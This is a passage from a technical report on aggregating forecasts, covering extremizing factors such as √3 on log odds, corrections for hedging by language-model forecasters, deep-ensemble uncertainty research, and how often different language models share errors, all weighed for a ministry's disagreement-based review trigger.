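The leading example is economic growth. Growth has averaged 3% a year, and three models now predict 3.5%, 1.5% and −1%. Whoever combines the forecasts knows the 3% average but not how the models' information overlaps. The rule averages the three forecasts, which gives 1.33%, and multiplies the distance between that figure and 3% by a factor *d* that depends on the number of models. For three models *d* is 1.42, which moves the estimate to 0.64%. The factor is 1.29 for two models and 1.53 for five, and it approaches √3 as the number grows.

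The best extremizing factor is 1 when all *k* experts have the same information, and can be as high as *k* when each holds an independent part of the total. Neyman and Roughgarden look for a compromise that does as well as possible in the worst case. They score a rule by its improvement over the base rate, as a share of the improvement that someone with every expert's information would achieve. For three experts, averaging secures at least 52% of that improvement and extremizing at least 60%.

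These guarantees require roughly that each additional expert's information is worth less the more one already knows. This condition is easy to break. For example, a deal might go through only if two ministers vote the same way, where each vote is a coin toss and each of two forecasters knows one of the votes. Both forecasters say 50%. Together they know the answer, but no formula can extract it from two forecasts of 50%, and a disagreement trigger would not flag the question.

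So the worst-case factor for moving an average of real-valued estimates away from a known prior approaches √3 as the number of experts grows. This result isn't about log odds, and applying the factor directly to probabilities can give impossible values. With a base rate of 50%, for example, an average of 90% would become 119%.

Sevilla (2021), in *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts*, applied the theorem to log odds and described this as a personal reading of it. Neyman saw a draft and cautioned that it was unclear what a baseline means for log odds, that the theorem's measure of success might not be the one that matters, and that the factor should ultimately come from data. On 899 resolved Metaculus questions, with recent forecasts weighted more heavily, the mean of log odds had a Brier score of 0.116. Neyman's factor, measured from 50%, improved the score to 0.111, as good as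 a factor of 1.55 that Sevilla had tuned on the same questions. The case for a factor near √3 on log odds therefore rests on this kind of test, not on the theorem.

The table applies the factor to three sets of forecasts. The last column shows the result if every forecaster started from 50% and found independent evidence.

| Forecasts | Mean | Mean of log odds | Log odds × √3 | Independent evidence |
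|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, 70%, 80% | 70% | 71% | 82% | 93% |
| 20%, 90% | 55% | 60% | 67% | 69% |
| 10%, 15%, 20%, 30%, 75% | 30% | 27% | 15% | 0.6% |

For the first set, the log odds are 0.41, 0.85 and 1.39. Their mean is 0.88, and multiplying by √3 gives 1.52, or 82%. This is higher than any of the three forecasts, as it should be if each forecaster has seen only part of the evidence. Moving from 70% to 82% improves the average Brier score only if such events happen more than 76% of the time, the midpoint between the two. A ministry can check how often they happen using its own resolved questions.

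The third set is the ceasefire panel from the start of this report. Extremizing gives 15%, the same figure the analyst entered after finding that the 75% forecast relied on a misread report. The formula uses only the probabilities, so it would also have given 15% if the 75% forecast had relied on a genuine announcement that the other forecasters missed.

### When to move the other way

The log-odds formula pushes forecasts away from 50%, which is the wrong starting point for many questions. Lichtendahl and colleagues give the example of Phoenix, where it rains on about 10% of days. A 40% forecast of rain there is bolder than a 30% forecast because it is further from what everyone knew beforehand. A formula centred on 50% would lower the 40% forecast because it is below 50%.

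If ceasefires of this kind usually have a 10% chance, the five forecasts are on average above the base rate, and multiplying their distance from it by √3 on the log-odds scale gives 46%. Measuring from 50% with the same factor gave 15%. In Sevilla's test, measuring from 36%, the share of questions that had resolved Yes, improved the Brier score from 0.111 to 0.106, although a forecaster at the time would not have known the exact share. An organisation that asks unusual questions may have no reliable base rate.

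Lichtendahl and colleagues also explain when the aggregate should be less extreme than the average forecast. They distinguish what everyone knows, what each expert knows privately, and what all the experts know but the decision maker does not. If the experts add only private information to what everyone knows, each forecast includes the same starting point, so the average gives it too much weight and usually needs to be pushed away from it. Information that the experts share but the decision maker lacks weakens the case for that push and can mean the average should be pushed toward the starting point instead.

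One of their examples, about loans, shows that the same two forecasts can require moving the average toward 1 or back toward 50%, depending on whether the experts saw the same evidence. Before seeing any loans, everyone regards all default rates as equally likely, so the chance that the next borrower defaults is 50%. Two experts then look at two past loans each. One saw two defaults and says 75%, the other saw one and says 50%, and the average is 62.5%. If they looked at four different loans, three of the four defaulted, and the correct aggregate is higher than the average, at 66.7%. If they had one loan in common, it must have defaulted, because both of the first expert's loans did. Two of the three loans therefore defaulted, and the correct aggregate is lower than the average, at 60%.

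Shrinkage moves the average forecast toward the base rate, which may not be toward 50%. If the base rate is 10% and the average is 30%, the forecast moves closer to zero.

Lichtendahl and colleagues fitted their method to the outputs of three machine-learning models on about a million US home loans and 73,000 used cars. The best combination was more extreme than the average forecast in about 80% of cases and less extreme in the other 20%. Moving the average toward 0 or 1 was therefore usually warranted, even though the models had learned from the same records and shared a good deal of information. The gains were very small. On the loans, the average logarithmic loss was 0.2347 for the simple mean, 0.2329 for the ordinary log-odds formula with fitted weights, and 0.2327 for their method.

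### Is 67% a defensible answer to 20% and 90%?

The log odds of 20% and 90% are −1.39 and 2.20. Their average is 0.41, or 60%, and multiplying that average by √3 raises the forecast to 67%. This looks odd, because the two forecasters disagree sharply, yet the aggregate is more confident than their mean of 55%.

A combined forecast of 67% is defensible if the two forecasters have separate and sound evidence. Starting from even odds, one forecaster's evidence multiplies the odds by 1/4, giving 20%, and the other's multiplies them by 9, giving 90%. Together these give odds of 9 to 4, or 69%, which is much closer to 67% than to the simple average of 55%. The 90% forecast counts for more because it reflects stronger evidence.

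Pushing forecasts toward 0 or 1 is hard to defend if the difference between them is noise. When two runs of one model read the same documents and return 20% and 90%, neither has evidence that the other lacks, and the natural response is to run the model again and average. In the earlier calculation, a typical standard deviation of 15 points within questions and 25 across them led to a multiplier of 1.36 for calibrated forecasters. If five forecasters instead share one calibrated view and each adds independent random error, they could produce the same 15 and 25 points, but the best multiplier would be 0.91, a slight pull toward the base rate, because some of the variation in the aggregate is leftover noise.

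Third, the forecasters may know the same facts but disagree about how the world works. One may believe that governments sign once their armies are exhausted, and the other that they never sign before an election. If one of them is right and each is equally likely to be, a forecast of 55% has an expected reducible error of 0.123 and a forecast of 67% has one of 0.137. Extremizing increases the error slightly, but most of the error comes from not knowing which view is correct. An analyst who could find out would remove the whole 0.123. If the right answer was instead 69% because the evidence was separate, using 55% would add only 0.020, so choosing the wrong formula is a much smaller mistake than leaving a resolvable conflict unresolved.

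Disagreement is thus a reason to pool information when forecasters have different information, to average their forecasts when the differences are noise, and perhaps to ask for review when they hold conflicting models of the world. The standard deviation is 35 points in all three versions of this example, so it can't distinguish between them. *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) uses a model that separates bias, information and noise in geopolitical forecasts to find out which of them an aggregation method improves. But the paper studies this across many forecasts, and a review trigger has to be applied to a single one.

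One of the two researchers behind the √3 result, replying to Sevilla, suspected that the push toward 0 or 1 should be smaller when experts' forecasts vary less, because the experts probably share more information. This may well be right for human experts who did their own research, but it is a riskier assumption for language models, whose repeated runs can differ widely on identical documents. A system that treated all disagreement as a sign of different information would make the largest adjustments to its most erratic forecasts.

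Before calling an analyst, the ministry could learn more by running its forecasters again. Running each forecaster several times on unchanged documents would show how much of the spread is noise. Giving every forecaster all the documents the others found would show how much came from different information. If the forecasts then converge, they already reflect the pooled evidence, and pushing them further toward 0 or 1 would count it twice. If they still disagree, the forecasters are interpreting the same evidence differently, and the analyst can examine those differences. Convergence doesn't prove accuracy, since the forecasters with identical documents in Li and colleagues' example all followed the misleading one.

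### Bridgewater's test and the hedging of language models

Language models may also need extremizing for a reason unrelated to how they differ. Bridgewater, the investment firm behind *AIA Forecaster*, argues that the models hedge by giving forecasts too close to 50%. They may give 60% to an event with a true probability of 85%, or 95% to a certain event because unexpected things can happen. The firm suspects that training on human feedback causes this. If all the forecasters hedge in this way, they can agree closely on a forecast that is too close to 50%.

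Bridgewater tested several corrections on questions from ForecastBench, a public forecasting benchmark, starting from the mean of ten runs per question. One was log-odds extremizing, which averages the runs' log odds and multiplies the result by √3. For another, Platt scaling, Bridgewater averaged the probabilities first and then multiplied the log odds of that average by the same factor. Platt scaling can also learn its parameters from resolved questions.

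| Correction | Brier score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.1140 |
| Log-odds extremizing, factor √3 | 0.1085 |
| Platt scaling, factor √3 | 0.1076 |
| Platt scaling, fitted to the other questions in the benchmark | 0.1071 |
| Platt scaling, fitted to a different benchmark | 0.1104 |

Every correction helped, and the best fixed one improved the score by about 6%. Fitting the parameters to a different set of questions lost nearly half of that gain, so an organisation should be wary of using parameters fitted by another. Bridgewater chose Platt scaling partly because it can be applied after a supervisor agent revises the mean.

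The test shows that the forecasts were too close to 0.5. It does not by itself show why, because pooling different information would produce the same pattern. Another of the firm's results supports hedging as the explanation. The best coefficient for its own system on these questions was 2.27, against 1.72 for the superforecasters' predictions. Ten runs of one system presumably share more information than a group of people does, so if varied information were the main reason to extremize, the system should have needed the smaller coefficient.

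The firm's two published examples of hedging are less convincing. In one, a model plainly hedges when forecasting whether a swimming record will survive another month. It calculates that the record has more than a 99% chance of surviving any given week, then lowers its forecast from 98% to 97% to allow for unknowns. In the other, it gives a corporate bond index a 60% chance of rising over a month, which is close to the base rate, since such indices have risen in about 61% of months. The correction turns 60% into 67%, which improved the score because the index did rise. It would improve scores on average only if such forecasts came true more than about 63% of the time.

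*AIA Forecaster* finds that the largest gains came from forecasts of 60–80% and 20–40%, and stresses that such a correction helps only when the forecast is already on the right side of 50%. If all the forecasters make the same error, extremizing makes it worse. Suppose they all relied on the same false report and put a ceasefire at 70%. Extremizing by a factor of √3 would raise this to 81%, and if the governments then failed to sign, the Brier score would be 0.66 instead of 0.49.

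The correction also raises the standard that human review has to meet. At the ministry's illustrative value of €100 for each 0.01 of Brier score, Bridgewater's gain of 0.0064 is worth €64 per question and takes no analyst time. Suppose a review improves an uncorrected forecast by 0.015, the break-even point at €150 per review. If the correction alone would have gained 0.0064, the analyst has added only 0.0086, worth €86. A fair trial of review would therefore compare the analysts' forecasts with the corrected aggregates. The review queue need not change, because multiplying all log odds by the same factor changes neither the ranking of the aggregates by closeness to 50% nor the spread of the original forecasts.

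## Experiments with deep ensembles

A deep ensemble is a group of neural networks that learn the same task separately and whose outputs are averaged to give the final prediction. Much of the case for treating disagreement as a sign of error comes from experiments with such ensembles. Most of these experiments use image classification, where researchers know the right answer to every test case and can check directly whether disagreement signals error. The networks usually share a design and a training set, so they are much more alike than five forecasters from five companies.

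### The standard recipe

*Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) described the method that later work adopted. The method uses several networks, five by default, and gives each one different random starting weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts. Each network trains independently on the whole dataset, in its own random order. Training optimises a proper scoring rule, such as the log score or the Brier score, and the ensemble's prediction is the mean of the networks' probabilities. The researchers also trained the networks on examples altered slightly to make them hard to classify, but this step is optional.

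Older ensemble methods train each member on a random resample of the data so that the members differ. With neural networks this made the results worse, probably because a resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples. Random initial weights and a random ordering of the training data produced enough variety.

The table gives results on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, with Brier scores added up over the categories.

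| Networks averaged | Share of images misclassified | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.2% | 0.317 |
| 2 | 20.5% | 0.294 |
| 5 | 19.1% | 0.280 |
| 10 | 18.7% | 0.275 |

These scores closely fit the earlier formula for averaging away private errors, with those errors adding about 0.046 to a single network's score. Even averaging an unlimited number of networks would therefore lower the score only to about 0.27. About 85% of a single network's score comes from errors that all the networks share or that no network could avoid.

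Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits, then tested them on images of letters. No digit is the right answer for a letter, so a good prediction spreads its probability widely. Adding networks to the ensemble made its average prediction less confident on letters but left it confident on digits. A rival method, which gets several predictions from one network by switching off random parts of it, still classified some letters as digits with near certainty. The ensemble members agreed most on the letter I, which looks like a 1, so a disagreement trigger would not have flagged those errors for review.

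The researchers then mixed digits and letters and measured accuracy only on cases where the ensemble's confidence exceeded a threshold. The ensemble was much more accurate on its confident cases than the rival method. For cases below the threshold, they suggested a simpler model or a "human in a loop". This is a review trigger based on the confidence of the averaged prediction, which for a yes-or-no event means sending the aggregates nearest 50% to review. Disagreement can affect this trigger, because when networks assign high confidence to different digits, their average has low confidence. But the experiment doesn't separate the effect of disagreement from that of low confidence in the individual networks, so it supports the baseline at least as much as it supports a trigger based on spread.

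### Why random starts give different networks

Training adjusts a network's weights step by step to lower its error, and many different sets of weights can give a low error. In *Deep Ensembles*, Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019) measured the share of test images that two networks classified differently. Snapshots from a single training run made similar predictions, even when their weights were far apart. Networks trained from different random starts reached similar accuracy but disagreed on many more images. The researchers also generated variants of one finished network in four ways, and all the variants made predictions close to the original's. The gap between such variants and independent runs was wider on harder tasks and with more powerful networks.

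*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) reports a similar result for small language models that shared the early part of their training and then continued separately. Models that separated halfway through had about 63% less spread than models trained independently from the start. The fitted curve implies about 82% less spread for models that separated with only a tenth of the training left. Some pairs shared most of their training and then adapted only a small set of added weights, a common way to customize a model that needs little compute. Their spread was lower by a further factor of two to four.

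This suggests that an organisation should be wary of building a panel from several customized versions of one model, since their agreement may mostly reflect shared training. Repeated runs of one model have identical training. Their forecasts can still differ widely, as the erratic single forecasts in *AIA Forecaster* show, but those differences come from sampling and search rather than from separate training.

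### When the data shift

Data shift occurs when a model is used on cases that differ from those it was trained on. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) compared ensembles of ten networks with other methods on images distorted in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five levels of intensity. Every method became less accurate and less well calibrated as the distortion grew. The methods had similar calibration at mild levels, but the ensembles were the most accurate and best calibrated at stronger ones. Five networks were enough for most of the gain, although larger ensembles of up to 50 did slightly better.

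Ovadia and colleagues also tested temperature scaling, which rescales a single network's confidence by a factor fitted to cases with known answers. The method worked well on images like those used to fit the factor, but its calibration error rose sharply when the images were more heavily distorted. Bridgewater's correction for hedging had a similar weakness.

Ensembles were not the best method in every test. On heavily rotated or displaced digits, an approximate Bayesian method, which learns a range of values for each weight, had a better Brier score. When the digit classifiers were given letters, most methods gave wrong answers with high confidence.

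### Can one larger network do the same?

An ensemble of four networks has four times as many weights as one of its members, so its advantage could come from its size. Ovadia and colleagues checked this by doubling the width of single networks, which did not help under medium or strong distortion. In *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) made a stricter comparison, between ensembles and single networks of about the same accuracy. They agreed that ensembles outperform their own members, but disputed that disagreement among the members provides something a better single network lacks.

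Abe and colleagues tested the claim that disagreement warns of unfamiliar data. They extended the earlier Brier-score split to many categories and used it to separate the networks' average uncertainty from the variance between them. In 13 ensembles, the variance was generally higher on unfamiliar images, which fits the claim, but the individual networks were also less certain on those images. When the comparison was limited to familiar and unfamiliar images on which the networks were equally uncertain, the variance was nearly the same. The remaining differences were a few percentage points at most or not statistically significant. Disagreement was therefore not an independent warning, since the individual networks' uncertainty already accounted for it.

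This weakens the case for using spread to detect unfamiliar cases. But using spread as a review trigger requires that it distinguish wrong answers from right ones among cases with the same aggregate, whether or not they are familiar, and the experiment did not test whether it can.

The researchers next compared an ensemble of four networks with a single wider network, image by image. Both had a Brier score of about 0.084 on ordinary test images and about 0.210 on a newly collected set. For each image, the researchers calculated how much the ensemble and the wider network each improved on a single small network. The two improvements had a correlation of 0.81 on the ordinary images and 0.76 on the new ones, about as high as between two equally accurate ensembles. Since an ensemble's gain under the Brier score equals its spread, the images with high disagreement tend to be those on which a larger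 network would do better.

This is somewhat encouraging for an organisation, because a review trigger is meant to find reducible errors, and an error that a larger network would correct is reducible. However, the natural remedy would be to ask a stronger model, which costs much less than a morning of an analyst's time. A ministry that already uses the strongest models available doesn't have that option.

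Abe and colleagues plotted accuracy on shifted images against accuracy on ordinary ones. Single networks fell close to a line, so one figure predicts the other, and the ensembles fell on practically the same line. So did ensembles of four networks with different designs but similar accuracy. This suggests that an ensemble is only about as accurate under data shift as a single network with the same accuracy on ordinary images. Ovadia and colleagues probably reached a different conclusion because their double-width networks did not match the ensembles' accuracy. Abe and colleagues still consider ensembles a reliable way to improve a model, partly because it can be hard to train a single network that performs as well.

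Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2024), in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, explain these results with a simplified model. An overparameterized model has more adjustable numbers than training examples and can fit those examples exactly. Their models pass the input through many randomly chosen functions and learn only how to weight the results. They prove that an infinite ensemble of such models makes the same predictions as a single infinitely wide one. The variance between the members on a given input is therefore

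average of (one member's prediction − the infinitely wide model's prediction)²

The variance among the ensemble's predictions shows how much a prediction would typically change if the model were much larger. If the random functions follow a normal distribution, the variance is also proportional to a standard Bayesian measure of uncertainty. With more realistic functions, the two can differ considerably. The proof covers models trained without regularization (a penalty that keeps weights small), and the equivalence is only approximate when a little regularization is used. Real neural networks behaved similarly in experiments, though the match was less exact.

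An infinitely wide model can still be wrong, and the variance does not include its error. The spread of an ensemble's predictions therefore does not reflect the errors its members share, including any that a larger model trained on the same data would also make.

### What happens when training forces networks to differ

Even if disagreement is useful, training for more of it can make an ensemble worse. *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2023) tested four training objectives that reward or penalize differences between members, using 574 ensembles. Rewarding differences improved 73% of 86 ensembles of small networks. It made 61% of 134 ensembles of large networks worse, and another 29% of these showed no significant change.

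Large networks classify most images correctly and with high confidence. Suppose four networks each give the right category 99%. They can disagree more only if at least one becomes less confident. If that network drops to 60%, the average falls to about 89%. Abe and colleagues found that most of the added disagreement fell on images that an ordinary ensemble classified correctly, rather than on those it misclassified, where disagreement could improve the ensemble. If disagreement triggered human review, these correctly classified images would cause false alarms.

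The researchers also tried a gentler way to get variety, by combining networks of different designs but similar accuracy. At the same member accuracy, mixed ensembles did slightly better than uniform ones. But choosing more accurate members helped far more than choosing more varied ones, and the best ensembles consisted of strong networks that nearly always agreed.

How far this applies to forecasting depends on how often the forecasters are both confident and right. Image classifiers usually are, but someone forecasting a ceasefire seldom can be. Abe and colleagues found that forced diversity could still help large networks that predict quantities, because one network's overestimate can cancel another's underestimate. The errors in forecasts of 30% and 50% for the same event can cancel in the same way. Grok 4's value to Mantic's team also suggests that diversity can help forecasting.

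### Replies and tests on language models

*Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a review, calls deep ensembles the "de facto gold standard" for estimating a network's uncertainty, although their advantage narrows once the individual members are calibrated. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) gives a theoretical reply to the complaint that ensemble variance has no clear statistical meaning. It divides the variation between trained networks into a part due to randomness in training and a part due to which examples happened to be in the dataset. An ensemble trained on one dataset captures the first part, which seems to be the larger. Neither part includes errors that every network would make.

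*Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) reports less favourable results for networks that learn from linked data, such as readings from connected traffic sensors. Separately trained ensemble members made very similar predictions, even under data shift, when their errors grew. Averaging their predictions improved the log score by less than 3%.

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tested the idea on much larger models, including the public Pythia and Qwen families. The models predicted the next token, a word or part of a word, in recent web text. The researchers divided a model's reducible error into a visible part, which equals the spread and is removed by averaging, and an invisible part, which remains in the average. In their fits for the public models, a tenfold increase in size reduced the spread by roughly 24% to 37% and the invisible part by roughly 42%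 to 53%. Larger models thus disagree less, but disagreement makes up a larger share of their reducible error. The size of that share is uncertain because nobody knows exactly how much of the error in predicting text is irreducible.

The researchers also compared spread with the entropy of a single model's prediction for finding the places in a text with the most reducible error. Spread worked better for the larger public models. This is the most encouraging result for a disagreement trigger in this line of research. Unlike image classification, next-word prediction resembles forecasting in that much of the uncertainty is irreducible, because a sentence can often continue in many ways. However, the researchers had to use a larger language model as a stand-in for the true probabilities, so any mistake it shared with the ensemble did not count as an error.

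These results are only a partial answer to Abe and colleagues on whether ensembles are worth building. Most of the language-model ensembles still predicted text worse than a single larger model with the same total size or training compute. The gap generally shrank as the models grew, and some ensembles beat the single model on specialized text such as chess games and musical notation, where the spread could be several times higher. Penalizing similarity between models during training raised the spread but made the individual models worse, which cancelled most of the benefit.

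### Disagreement as an estimate of test error

Other work uses disagreement to estimate how often a network is wrong without knowing the correct answers. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, trained pairs of networks on 10,000 small photographs and counted how often the two chose different categories for new images. Networks that differed only in their random start disagreed on 30.7% of the images and were wrong on 33.7%. Networks trained on separate halves of the data disagreed on 35.4% and were wrong on 34.1%. The two rates were close in both cases, though they didn't have to be. Two networks that are each wrong on a third of the images could disagree on anywhere from none of them to two-thirds.

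The explanation depends on calibration. Imagine a large ensemble and a group of images on which 80% of the networks choose "cat" and 20% choose "dog". Two networks picked at random disagree with probability

0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32

If the ensemble is calibrated, 80% of these images are cats. The probability that a randomly picked network labels a cat "dog" or a dog "cat" is then 0.32 again, because the correct label is distributed like the prediction of one more network. This is the error rate of a single network, and the majority's choice would be wrong on only 20% of the images.

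The equality between disagreement and error holds on average over many images but often fails for individual ones. Disagreement is more common than error on some images and less common on others, and these differences roughly cancel. The equality also held approximately under some kinds of data shift, such as shifts between several pairs of image styles (photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches), but not under all of them.

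Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, object that the argument is circular. Before relying on the equality, one must know that the ensemble is calibrated on the new data, and checking this requires the right answers. With those answers, one can measure the error directly. Jiang and colleagues concede this in their paper, though they think one can usually assume calibration when the new data resemble the training data.

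To check that assumption, Kirsch and Gal trained 25 networks on one set of photographs and tested them on similar images and on a shifted set. Calibration worsened as they included images with more disagreement, even without any shift, and was markedly worse on the shifted set. The estimate is therefore least trustworthy on the cases a trigger would flag. Disagreement was more reliable for ranking cases than for matching the error rate, since the error rate still rose almost linearly with disagreement, and a trigger needs only the ranking.

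Kirsch and Gal also show that the equality holds without an ensemble. The disagreement rate is the expected error if the combined probabilities were correct, and a single calibrated network's probabilities give the same estimate. For a yes-or-no question with probability *p*, the disagreement rate is 2*p*(1 − *p*), twice the expected Brier score of a calibrated forecast. Ranking questions by this rate is the same as ranking them by how close *p* is to 50%. This well-known result is therefore evidence for the baseline, but it does not show whether spread adds information to it.

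### What carries over to forecasters from different companies

Separate training probably helps panels of AI forecasters too. Models from different companies have different starting weights, designs and training runs, so their forecasts should vary more than those from several versions of one model. But separate training doesn't prevent the errors models share because their training text overlaps or because they use the same news reports.

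In a standard deep ensemble, no network is better than another except by luck, so a large difference on one case suggests something about that case. But forecasters from different companies can differ permanently. Suppose one forecaster always gives a probability halfway between the others' forecast and 50%. When the others give 95%, it gives 72.5%, and when they give 55%, it gives 52.5%. The gap is nine times wider on the first question, so a trigger based on raw spread would mostly select questions on which the other forecasters are confident. Using resolved questions to correct each forecaster's calibration before measuring the spread would remove much of this effect. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also point out that when members differ in ability, an average that beats the typical member may still do worse than the best one.

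Jiang and colleagues' estimate cannot be applied to forecasters unchanged, because it is based on choices rather than probabilities. If five forecasters all correctly give an event a 70% chance, they all choose Yes and show no disagreement, but such events fail to happen 30% of the time. This problem was rare in the image experiments because most photographs have one right answer that a better network could find.

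Data shift is also harder to avoid in forecasting. Ovadia and colleagues could vary the blur and measure its effect the same day, while a ministry may not learn for months that a new war has made its forecasters less reliable. A spread threshold that worked on last year's election questions could fail on this year's ceasefire questions, and the ministry cannot check until enough of those have resolved.

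## How often different language models make the same mistake

A disagreement trigger misses more errors when language models from different companies often make the same mistakes. Most measurements of this overlap come from tests with an answer key, which supply thousands of questions at once. Evidence from forecasting is newer and harder to interpret.

### Agreement between models that are both wrong

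*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two language models choose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question. It compared 349 models on 12,032 questions from a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face, and 71 models on 14,042 questions from Helm, a Stanford leaderboard. Accurate models often agree because both are right, so the study counted only questions that both models in a pair got wrong. On Helm, where each question has three wrong answers, the average pair chose the same one 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time for random choice. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which have ten options, the average was 42%, compared with about 13% for random choice.

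Models from the same company, or with the same architecture, shared more errors. But accurate models also shared more errors than weak models did, even after the researchers allowed for company and architecture. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between the two. An organisation therefore can't assume that models from different companies make independent errors.

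Random choice is a weak baseline, however, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that accurate models may choose the wrong answers closest to being right. Mistakes in the answer key would have a similar effect, since the best models would all give the right answer and be marked wrong.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, designed a measure called Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement, or CAPA, that covers all the questions and corrects for accuracy:

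CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the probability that the two models would pick the same option if each drew its answer at random from its own stated probabilities. Chance agreement is the probability that two independent models with the same accuracies would agree if their wrong answers were spread evenly over the wrong options. Two models that are each right on 90% of four-option questions would agree by chance on 0.9² + 0.1²/3, or 81%, of them. If they actually agree on 90%, their CAPA is 0.46. For two models that are each right only half the time, chance agreement is 33%, and the same 90% observed agreement gives a CAPA of 0.85.

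The researchers sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same group. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes. Mistakes were only slightly more similar on harder questions, so difficulty explains little of this trend. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions.

Neither measure carries over well to forecasting. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so two models that are both wrong necessarily agree. CAPA is 0 for two forecasters who answer 50% to every question, even though their forecasts are identical, because independent models of that accuracy would agree just as often.

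### Nine judges and unanimous errors

Companies often use several language models as judges and take a majority vote. Kohli tested a panel of nine judges from seven model families on 1,000 pairs of sentences. The judges had to decide whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and their most common label counted as the right answer.

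The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones. The majority vote was right on 72.0% of the pairs, and the best single judge on 71.8%. When Kohli simulated judges with the same individual error patterns but independent votes, the majority was right on about 94%. On two similar datasets, the best single judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. Apart from one unstable method, more sophisticated ways of weighting the votes recovered at most 11% of the shortfall in any dataset.

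Kohli's figures also show what a disagreement trigger would have caught:

| | Pairs | Majority wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nine judges agreed | 319 | 29 | 9.1% |
| At least one disagreed | 681 | 251 | 36.9% |

Sending every disputed pair to a person would have caught 90% of the errors but required reviewing 68% of the pairs. Disagreement was therefore informative, but 9.1% of unanimous answers were still wrong. Independent judges of this quality would have been unanimously wrong only about 0.02% of the time. On another 22 pairs, all nine judges were wrong but split between the two wrong labels, so the trigger would have flagged those pairs.

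Some of the 29 unanimous errors may be disputable, because people often disagree about these sentences and the label treated as correct is only the one they chose most often. The judges also tended to label pairs as contradictions when people did not, which may reflect a stricter definition of contradiction. These differences are unlikely to explain all the shared errors, because on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of the people agreed, the nine judges were still equivalent to only 2.7 independent ones.

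*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found a lower average correlation, 0.21, in a panel of ten judges, which made the panel equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. As in Kim and colleagues' data, the most accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different providers.

### Testing the 0.77 figure for forecasters

Spiro found a correlation of 0.77 among the errors of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro in forecasts on 568 resolved Metaculus questions. Each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the correlation is higher because the outcome is the same for all three models.

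Suppose 40% of events happen, and two forecasters who know nothing answer 50% every time, give or take 5 points of independent noise. Their errors have a correlation of 0.99, because both are close to −50 points when the event happens and +50 when it does not. Kim and colleagues' third dataset, in which 20 models rated how well résumés matched job descriptions, has a milder form of this problem. The models' errors, measured against a human rating, had a correlation of about 0.65 across companies, but any quirk in that rating would appear in every model's error.

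Spiro's published figures are detailed enough to work out how much the models actually disagreed. The variance of a model's errors is its Brier score minus the square of its average error. Subtracting one model's error from another's cancels the outcome and leaves the gap between their forecasts, so

average squared gap = variance₁ + variance₂ − 2 × covariance + (difference in average error)²

For GPT-4o and Claude, this is 0.169 + 0.156 − 0.267 + 0.002 = 0.060, and its square root is about 25 percentage points. The other pairs were further apart.

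| Pair | Error correlation | Typical gap between forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Claude | 0.82 | 25 points |
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 0.75 | 29 points |
| Claude and Gemini | 0.74 | 29 points |

These typical gaps give extra weight to the largest gaps, so many questions will have had smaller ones. Even so, the forecasts had a typical standard deviation of 16 points, just over the ministry's threshold of 15 in the ceasefire example. By the ambiguity decomposition, the mean of the three forecasts would have had a Brier score of about 0.150, better than the best single model's 0.161. The models disagreed enough for averaging to help and for a trigger to measure their disagreement, although Spiro describes them as "a single oracle with noise".

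The models also shared real mistakes. The Metaculus community scored 0.084 on the same questions, and that score includes the community's own errors, so luck probably contributes no more than that. The models' error variance averaged about 0.16, so luck can account for at most about half of it. Even if luck accounts for half, by the earlier calculation the errors that a better forecaster could have avoided would have a correlation of roughly 0.5. All three models also overestimated the chance that events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

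It is unclear how far this applies to forecasters in late 2026. Spiro's models are several generations old and were prompted to reply with only a number. They also had no search tool, so all three probably missed much of the same recent news.

Some models' training data may also have included the answers, because many of the questions had resolved before training ended. Spiro flagged 27.1% of the questions as probable leaks because all three models gave confident, correct forecasts, and found a correlation of 0.78 on the rest. But this filter also removes easy questions, and it keeps those on which only one or two models had learned the outcome in training. On the remaining questions, the models' Brier scores were between 0.21 and 0.25, hardly better than answering 50% every time.

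The comparison with human crowds is weaker still. Spiro takes the range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people from a 2014 paper by Mannes, Soll and Larrick, without showing that the paper used the same definition of error. That range would be surprisingly low for yes-or-no events. Two people with Brier scores of 0.12, of which 0.08 is irreducible, would have an error correlation of 0.67 even if their avoidable errors were independent. The claim that models' errors are three to five times as correlated as people's therefore probably compares different things.

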